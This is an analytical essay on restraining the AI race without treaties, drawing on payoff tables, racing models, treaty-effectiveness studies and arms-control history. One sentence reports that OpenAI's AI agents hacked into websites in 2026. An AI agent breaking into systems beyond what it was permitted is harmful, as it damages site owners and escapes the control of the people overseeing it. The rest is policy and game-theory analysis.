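# Governing AI without treaties: transparency, norms, costly commitments and payments for restraint

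## What treaties do, and why AI is being governed without them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have used treaties to cap nuclear arsenals, open markets, protect the ozone layer and ban landmines. No treaty yet limits how fast or how far anyone may develop artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete with one another, as do the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Each expects to gain from moving faster than its rivals, even if that reduces safety, and this expected gain is called the racing incentive. Restraint means giving up or delaying a step that an actor could take and would benefit from.

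Governing AI without treaties means securing restraint in other ways. Reporting duties, audits and inspections make an actor's conduct visible to others. Norms are shared expectations about conduct, and an actor that breaches them can lose customers, staff or standing. An actor can make a promise believable by giving something up in advance, or by arranging to lose something if it breaks its word. Others can also give it money, goods, access or security in return for holding back. How far these arrangements can replace a treaty depends on what the treaty would be needed to do.

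### Five jobs

A treaty can set a common rule, so that every party knows what counts as compliance and none loses business to rivals in countries with laxer laws. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study of the trade in made-to-order DNA, ranks treaties as the strongest governance tool largely for this reason, since a single unregulated supplier can become a safe haven. A treaty can also show whether parties are complying, through reports and inspections. It can penalize violations through sanctions, expulsion or the loss of benefits reserved for members. It can compensate states that lose from a rule, because a state with little to gain will sign only if others make it worthwhile. And it can last through changes of government, since a new leader inherits the obligation and must take a public step to end it.

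Few treaties do all of this. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, set a limit, provided for inspections and lasted through three changes of US president. It paid nobody, and its only penalty for cheating was the other side's freedom to respond. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention has different strengths. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* credits it with binding duties, a governing body, a permanent secretariat and room for later protocols, such as the one on illicit trade that the parties adopted in 2012. Uruguay relied heavily on the convention when defending its tobacco rules before a tribunal. The same article also notes that treaty negotiations may fail or produce an unworkable text, and that they cost a great deal now for benefits that arrive late. That delay is a bigger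 problem for a technology that changes within months.

### Temptation and mistrust

Which of the five jobs matters most depends on why the rivals race. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide once whether to restrain or race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

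If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one point more by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information doesn't change the outcome in a single round, because A still does better by racing even if it knows for certain that B is restraining. A penalty of more than one point for racing, or a payment of more than one point for restraint, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

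The game changes if the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same. This might happen because a developer racing alone bears most of the risk of an accident, or because its partners abandon it. A now prefers restraint if B restrains, by 3 to 2, but still prefers to race if B races, by 1 to 0. Neither side wants to race against a rival that restrains, but both may race because each fears the other will. If A puts the chance that B will restrain at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A therefore restrains only if *p* is above one half. This game is called the stag hunt. Visibility is a remedy here, because evidence that raises each side's estimate that the other will restrain above one half lets both choose restraint and get 3.

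Penalties or payments are needed to address temptation, and transparency and reassurance to address mistrust. A treaty with an enforcement clause can convert temptation into mistrust. A two-point penalty for racing against a restraining partner lowers the payoff from 4 to 2, and inspections can then address the remaining mistrust. Without a penalty, inspections don't reduce the temptation.

Nobody can measure these numbers directly. A government convinced that the first to build a very powerful system wins a lasting lead might choose 4, or even 40, while one that expects an unsafe system to hurt its maker first might choose 2. One tempted party is enough to start a race. If A's number is 4 and B's is 2, A races whatever B does, and B, expecting this, races too.

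### How often treaties achieve their aims

Substitutes for treaties are better compared with actual treaties than with an ideal one, and the record of actual treaties is, on average, poor. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered every quantitative evaluation they could find of treaties among more than two countries. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports that the ten-year project covered 11 databases, 24,096 records and 224 evaluations. About 82 of the evaluations, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to be pooled. The team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the size of an effect relative to its statistical uncertainty, so that outcomes as different as emissions and child labour could be compared on one scale.

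Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences if they don't comply.

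The team also compared four types of treaty clause. Transparency clauses provide for sharing information, oversight clauses for monitoring, complaint clauses for hearing grievances and enforcement clauses for sanctions on parties that break the rules. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement clauses showed promise. This fits the payoff table, but the evidence is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement clauses appeared in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. By that count, the finding outside trade and finance rests on two environmental treaties. Trade treaties worked with or without such clauses, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. A plausible reason is that a government which breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to close their own markets, so it faces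 a penalty even if the treaty has no enforcement clause.

Transparency clauses have shown no benefit, which should worry anyone who hopes to govern AI by disclosure, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The null result pools treaties on human rights, shipping and security, so it can't separate cases where states are tempted to cheat from cases where they mistrust each other. Disclosure should help a lot with mistrust but little with temptation.

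It is also hard to tell whether a treaty changes what states do, because states tend to join treaties they already meant to obey. Political scientists have argued for two decades over how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from this screening. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. The trade exception is also open to doubt. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, re-ran 94 statistical models from 16 studies and found that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, had a "significant" effect on 34 per cent of outcomes with little or no theoretical link to trade rules. Two of the largest intended effects that Hoffman's team recorded are similarly suspicious, because they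 link the General Agreement to less child labour and easier migration.

Evaluations that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found larger effects than those that measured from ratification or entry into force. The team reads this as a sign that negotiation and its publicity do more than law. If so, norms might achieve much of the same effect without a treaty, although the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were changing course anyway. Smaller negotiating forums also did better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. That trend looks most hopeful for a two-party agreement, such as an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, but the sample included no two-party treaties.

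Some treaties have also done better than the average suggests. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on why environmental treaties fail, makes an exception for the Montreal Protocol, which phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer members to comply, so it did the two things most needed to overcome a prisoner's dilemma.

### A weaker system that still works in parts

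New treaties also depend on governments keeping old ones, and that has become less reliable. In 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the UN climate convention and the scientific panel that advises governments on climate among them. In September the United States gave notice that it was leaving GRECO, a European anti-corruption watchdog it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to Lee's *US withdraws from European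 anti-corruption panel* (2026).

International courts have weakened as well. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, when American refusals to approve new members left it with too few to hear cases. A government that loses a ruling can now stall it by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The United States, which never joined the International Criminal Court, has campaigned against it since July 2026. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) reports that seven of the court's 125 members are leaving, including three that announced their decision in 2025, before the campaign began.

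New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. During 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The mine withdrawals are an uncomfortable precedent for AI because law-abiding democracies lawfully left a treaty when it began to put them at a disadvantage.

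Much of the treaty system is still in place. Well over a hundred states remain in the mine ban, and 118 members of the criminal court have not moved to leave. WTO panels still hear disputes, and most world trade still runs on WTO rules. For UN entities, the January order means ending American participation or funding, as IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains, so the bodies continue with less money. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) is scathing about the order but concedes that its practical effect is hard to measure, because the administration had already drifted away from some of the bodies. Treaties have plainly become worse at the fifth job, lasting through changes of government. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but a president was able to start the US withdrawal with a memorandum.

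### Binding law on AI

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell there, but it is one bloc's law, not an agreement between rivals. The nearest thing to a global treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation. The United States (under President Biden), the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in 2025, but China has not joined.

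Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind a country to its terms. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and at the end of 2025 it was still short of that number. Parties must keep the use of AI by public authorities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each may choose how to address private companies. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. Parties report to a conference of their peers, which cannot fine or sanction anyone. The convention gives frontier developers' governments a loose common rule and some reporting, but it does not limit how capable a model may become or how much computing power a developer may use to train it.

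Nothing stronger is likely to come from Washington soon. On 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his word for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with bad elements that need careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that China's President Xi had called that summer for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems, but at the summit he spoke of deeper cooperation without giving details.

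The American position reflects more than one president's preferences. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, hypothesise that Washington backs enforcement when it would change other countries' conduct a good deal and America's own very little. Enforcing a treaty on frontier AI would do the reverse, since American companies build most of the leading models. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that the United States needs little from other countries here, since it could restrain its developers through domestic law if it wanted to. Checking compliance would also mean giving outsiders access to model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), training processes or chip supplies, which both powers guard as strategic assets.

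Leicht also argues that governments keep revising their view of what AI is for and what it threatens, so a compromise between officials on deepfakes or copyright may be worthless once heads of government start to think about weapons. He expects agreements to be narrow and to come late, in response to a crisis. So far he looks right. After AI agents belonging to the American developer OpenAI hacked into websites in 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a treaty.

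### The case for a binding agreement

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the race, that only a binding agreement can stop it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the same summit that the lack of global governance of AI poses an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks are overdue. The reasoning behind this view is stronger than its current political prospects. Where the lone racer's payoff is 4, a promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't reduce the incentive to race, and openness only helps a rival see when to race ahead. Only states can ban exports, impose sanctions or shut a data centre. With several developers in several countries, a single holdout can undo everyone else's restraint, and the obvious remedy is a common rule with penalties.

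Nonbinding instruments also have a discouraging record. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, four years after governments adopted it. Most of the informed officials and experts interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code.

The weak point in the argument is the word "binding". A treaty is binding in law, but no world police force collects the penalty, and a state can usually leave. The International Criminal Court's statute, for example, requires one year's notice. Of the 33 formal treaties outside trade and finance in the Hoffman study, 31 had no enforcement clause. In the payoff table, restraint requires a penalty for racing or a reward for holding back, and in principle an insurer, a large customer or a rival government acting alone could supply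 either. It is much less certain that they can supply enough, or keep doing so after the next election or change of chief executive, whereas a good treaty sets the penalty in advance and makes leaving slow.

Defenders of treaties can also cite the Hoffman results in their favor, because the treaties that worked dealt with commerce, had few parties or carried penalties. An agreement between two governments over the sale and use of advanced chips could have all of these features, and it would be far more like a trade deal than like the Convention on the Rights of the Child. But it would need the signature of a government that has just told its main rival, in the rival's own country, that it will not allow such an agreement.

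## Formal models of transparency between rivals

In the stag hunt described earlier, rivals race only out of mistrust, so visibility is a remedy. In some more detailed models of technology races, visibility makes the race safer, while in others it makes disaster more likely. Much of this disagreement comes from what the rivals can see and whether they can still respond to it.

An outsider can learn about a developer's capability (how close it is to the system everyone wants to build), its safety practice (such as how thoroughly it tests its models before using them), or its compliance (whether it is keeping to a limit it has accepted). A leaked test score is evidence only of capability, while an arms inspector counting missiles gathers evidence of compliance.

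### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model with which later authors usually contrast their own. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without disaster, so if the winner chose *s* = 0.7, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent.

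A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The teams choose once, at the same time, under one of three information conditions: they know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

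With two teams and full information, the leader's safety level depends on when the follower would gain by overtaking. If the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is therefore secure as long as *s* − Δ is no larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. It gains nothing by being less safe than this limit allows, so its safety level is min(1, Δ/*e*), the same expression that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach.

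With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If *e* is 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 when *e* is 0.5, the follower could win by setting its own just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost. The leader can be fully safe only if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

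Solving the game for two teams, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams can't tell who is ahead. Each team then has to weigh a definite loss of safety against a modest gain in its chance of winning. When both can see that the race is close, the team that is behind can win by cutting safety slightly, so each undercuts the other until little safety remains. A large visible lead has the opposite effect. With *e* at 0.5, the lead is large enough for full safety in a quarter of races, but the added danger in close races outweighs that benefit.

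The paper's summary, that danger grows with what the teams know, is right as a comparison with total ignorance, but moving from private to public knowledge can either lower or raise the risk. In the top row of the table, learning the rival's capability as well as one's own lowers it. If capabilities range up to 4 instead of 1, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, public knowledge raises the risk at the same enmity from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent.

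*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. The obvious limitation of the 2016 model is that every team chooses only once. No team can slow down after seeing a rival slow down, so information about capability can only help a team decide how much safety to give up.

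### Watching a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the rivals respond. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps going, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

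If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is an upper limit to how far they will advance the technology. The limit is the point where the proportional gain in profit from moving slightly ahead of a rival that has stopped there no longer exceeds the risk of losing everything. For example, a further step isn't worth taking if it would increase profit at a rate of 8 per cent and bring disaster at a rate of 9 per cent. A firm that stops at this limit knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue. Both firms can work this out, so neither goes further. There is also a lower limit, because the technology always advances at least as far as a firm with no serious competitor would take it.

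The gap between floor and ceiling can be wide. In one of the paper's examples, the firms split a growing prize according to their relative progress. With one set of values from the paper's charts, a firm whose rival made no progress would stop at about 1.9 units of technology, while the ceiling for two competing firms is about 3.5. Competition can therefore push the technology almost twice as far, even with perfect visibility. If profits always grow faster than risk, there is no finite ceiling.

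The result changes if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's progress prolongs the danger. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes rational for each firm if it expects the other to do the same, and disaster is then certain. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second, and the technology overshoots the ceiling. The shorter the delay, the smaller the overshoot.

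Trust matters as well as speed. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that would both prefer to stop together from the outset, but suspect their rival of being the type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. Partly improving a poor monitoring system can make things worse, but only at intermediate levels of trust. Faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally now waits. Still faster detection restores the early stop.

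### Progress behind closed doors

A permanent stop is a poor model of AI development, because a company can pause for two weeks and start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let each firm change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether selfish firms will keep to the safe pace, a behavior they call pacing.

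Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safety line. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* a parameter that is higher when safety knowledge advances faster. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are possible. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising *g* to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller hazard is enough to sustain restraint.

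The middle region is again a stag hunt. In the paper's example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of current profit, against 0.3448 from racing immediately. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to rule out slowing down alone. If the leader expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, slowing down becomes the better choice.

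All this assumes that rivals can see each other's progress. AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the paper also considers a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead even if the discovery sets off an all-out race. Putting constant risks into the paper's formula, with the first set of values above and a discount rate of 3, gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

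| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

In this model, a racing firm can multiply its profits about sevenfold in one unit of time if its rival stands still, so at a hazard of 0.6 secrecy has to be very brief. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with employee-level access who tracks a developer's unreleased work. Such a commitment would help only in the middle rows of the table. Where the danger looks small, both firms race however much they see, and joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

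Visible capability is dangerous in the 2016 model because choices are final, so a rival's capability only shows a firm how much safety it must sacrifice to win. It is helpful in this newer model because firms can adjust, so they can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and respond if it is not. The newer model is more realistic for continuing competition between AI companies, but the older one may be closer to a final sprint that only one company can win.

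Both of the Fudenberg and Koh models depend heavily on the assumption that firms know the risk and agree about it, which plainly isn't true of developers. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 will race where one that puts it at 0.9 would be willing to pace. An evaluator who reports only on capability will not bring their estimates closer together.

### Shared ruin and the second mover

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a very large catastrophe need not make everyone careful. In the model, two players compete to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most mental work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader takes a prize *V*, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. So leading is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,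 and following is worth −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when they are compared. Leading beats following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger *D* widens this region without deterring anyone. If *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, the region runs from *V* = 2 to 12 when *D* is 10, and from 2 to 102 when *D* is 100.

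Beliefs about safety practice can make matters worse. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45. With *D* at 10, the prize needed to trigger deployment falls from 2 to 1, because deploying first now also seems to protect the world from a careless competitor. The more such a player fears disaster, the sooner it deploys. Openness about safety practice could help a great deal if the player underestimates its rival, but if the rival really is careless, openness will only confirm it.

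Tan expects openness about capability to calm the early stage of a race but destabilise the end. A leader that can verify that its rival is years away has time for safety work, while a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan does not formally model what each side knows, but the argument fits the Armstrong result that races are dangerous when they are visibly close. Tan proposes changing the payoffs, through liability posted in advance or a shared prize.

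The cancellation depends on comparing going first only with going second, and not with a world in which neither side deploys. If holding back leads the rival to hold back as well, the disaster can be avoided, *D* no longer appears on both sides, and its size matters again. Tan notes that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds stable cooperation when the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating. But in *Racing to Ruin* both firms are also already racing, and one firm can still end the race by stopping if its rival sees this quickly. The suicide region is therefore best read as describing what happens when neither side believes its restraint will be returned.

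### When being watched is dangerous

In the racing models, a firm loses little from being watched except the chance to cheat unseen, but states usually have more to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states rarely agree to limits even though arms races waste enormous sums and inspectors with enough access could detect almost any cheating. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the rival, but not so much that the rival can use the information to attack or outarm the state it is watching.

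In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. A offers B a better settlement of their disputes in exchange for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it catches B arming. Without inspections, A relies on its own spies and satellites, which is unilateral monitoring. A deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W*n − *V*p)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one.
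- λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds, which A then sees immediately.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded.
- *S* is the surplus, the total value that the deal saves the two states compared with having no deal.
- *k* is what B pays for one period's effort.
- *W*n is what conflict would be worth to B once it is newly armed.
- *V*p is what B gets if A catches and punishes it.

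The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If δ is 0.9, λ and *k* are both 0.1, and *W*n − *V*p is 4, the right side is 0.26. If *S* is 1, the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the detection chance must reach about 21 per cent. If *S* is 0.5, the detection chance must reach about 53 per cent. A deal worth less to both sides needs much better monitoring, because A has less to take away.

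Speed matters as much as value. If λ doubles to 0.2 and *S* stays at 1, the required detection chance rises from 21 to about 61 per cent. With λ at 0.1 and a surplus of only 0.25, even certain detection would fail. The proofs in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix avoid such cases by assuming that λ and *k* are very small, so that little arming can succeed before A reacts. That assumption is reasonable for battleships but bolder for AI, where a developer might make a decisive advance between two quarterly reports.

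If A's own means of detection aren't good enough, B can open itself to inspection. This raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. B must therefore stop short of the point where A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if A needs more openness to be assured than B can safely allow. In the model, the two sides always reach a deal when inspection reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat.

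The conflict between the two requirements is worst for capabilities that are small, quick to build, hard to tell from civilian ones or located next to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact. AI looks more like a cyber weapon in this respect, except that the largest data centres are hard to hide. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would in principle remove the problem, if both sides trust the inspector and neither can infiltrate the team. The same conditions apply to an embedded evaluator, who will see a developer's trade secrets along with its safety work.

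### Iraq, battleships and missiles

The two political scientists tested the theory in three very different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They chose the cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases are better evidence that the mechanism operates than of how often it decides the outcome.

Iraq had strong reasons to cheat after the 1991 Gulf War. It had come close to building a nuclear weapon and still had the experts to try again. It was also good at concealment. Outsiders found important parts of its weapons programmes only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons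 programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces big enough to conceal a laboratory.

Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and American officials took this as proof that it still had banned weapons. But it had suspended its programmes by 1996. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this danger. That is much harder to establish, because it assumes that a government that wanted Saddam gone would have settled for his disarmament.

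Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought it would soon hear of a new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not include inspections, and they held down construction until the mid-1930s. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. The victors of the First World War knew inspections could work because they had imposed them on Germany.

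Britain refused to accept inspections for itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, would have learned how little Britain had to back that promise. The Americans feared that Japan would find out too much about the defences of the Philippines. So competition in the air and on land continued while the naval limits held. Limits on AI could succeed in the same partial way, covering whatever outsiders can count while competition continues in everything else.

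During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could reliably count missiles in fixed silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a rare exception that needed inspections, because these missiles were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The United States first proposed access to any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections on their own territory either.

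The second round of talks succeeded because the negotiators asked for less access. The Americans proposed placing inspectors at a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans knew that some cheating would be possible, but they accepted the arrangement because the sensor provided good enough evidence of compliance while revealing very little about capability.

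## Formal models of commitments, threats and payments

Transparency alone won't stop a developer that is tempted to race. The developer can remove the temptation by ensuring that it would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise not to race, and a rival can remove it with a threat or a payment. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is a burden to whoever makes it when it fails and has to be carried out, while a promise is a burden when it succeeds and has to be kept.

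### Promises without a court

Schelling also observed that a company's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make a promise. People sign contracts with a company because a court can enforce them. Governments have no such court above them, and competition law might hinder two AI companies that agreed to slow down together. Schelling's alternative was for an actor to visibly and permanently give up some of its freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has reason to believe it will fight.

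In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a commitment credible. Tying hands means arranging to suffer later if one breaks one's word. An AI developer could do this by signing contracts that let its largest customers leave without penalty if it trains a model beyond a stated limit. Sinking costs means accepting a loss now, whatever happens later, as a developer would if it held back a finished model for three months and gave up the revenue.

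Suppose that A, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, deposits a bond worth 2 points with a third party and forfeits it if A races while B restrains. This has the same effect as the two-point treaty penalty, so A prefers restraint if B restrains. But if the terms make A forfeit the bond whenever it races, B can safely race. A would then get 0 for restraint and −1 for racing, so A restrains and B collects 4.

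A sunk cost doesn't change A's later choice, since A has already paid it. It can only reveal what sort of actor A is, and in a race it may not even do that. Suppose A is either sincere, with a payoff of 2 from racing alone, or a bluffer, with a payoff of 4. If B distrusts A, both race and each gets 1. B's trust raises a sincere developer's payoff from 1 to 3 and a bluffer's from 1 to 4, so the bluffer would pay more to look sincere.

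Fearon's model avoids this problem because it concerns threats to fight, where the state that cares most about an issue is willing to spend the most to show it. Leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

A promise of restraint needs a step that makes an untrustworthy actor lose more than a trustworthy one. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, built his theory of reassurance on such steps in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). With the numbers above, a sincere developer must lose less than 2 points by taking the step, and a bluffer more than 3. Letting in an embedded evaluator before any agreement exists might qualify. A developer with nothing to hide gives up some confidentiality, while one with a secret training run risks losing the whole advantage it was bluffing to get.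 A large donation to safety research doesn't qualify, because it costs both the same.

### Who stops first

A promise to stop if the other side stops seems to prevent exploitation, because if both sides keep such promises, they get either 3 points each or 1 point each, and neither gets 0. But both sides can keep racing while each waits for the other to stop, and whichever side stops first risks getting 0.

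Schelling's remedy was to divide a large promise into small ones. If the two sides split their restraint into ten equal steps, a first mover whose rival cheats loses a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, and the rival risks cooperation on the remaining steps to gain a tenth of a point. But at the last step, a cheater has no future cooperation to lose. If both sides know which step is last, they expect cheating there, so they have no future cooperation to protect at the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Small steps therefore suit a competition with no known end much better than a final sprint.

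In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that the leader slows down first. The follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. If the follower slowed down earlier, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all. A leader that is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle won't wait, because it would lose too much growth while remaining in danger. This is a lot to ask of the leading company or country, which has to give up its lead for safety that both will share.

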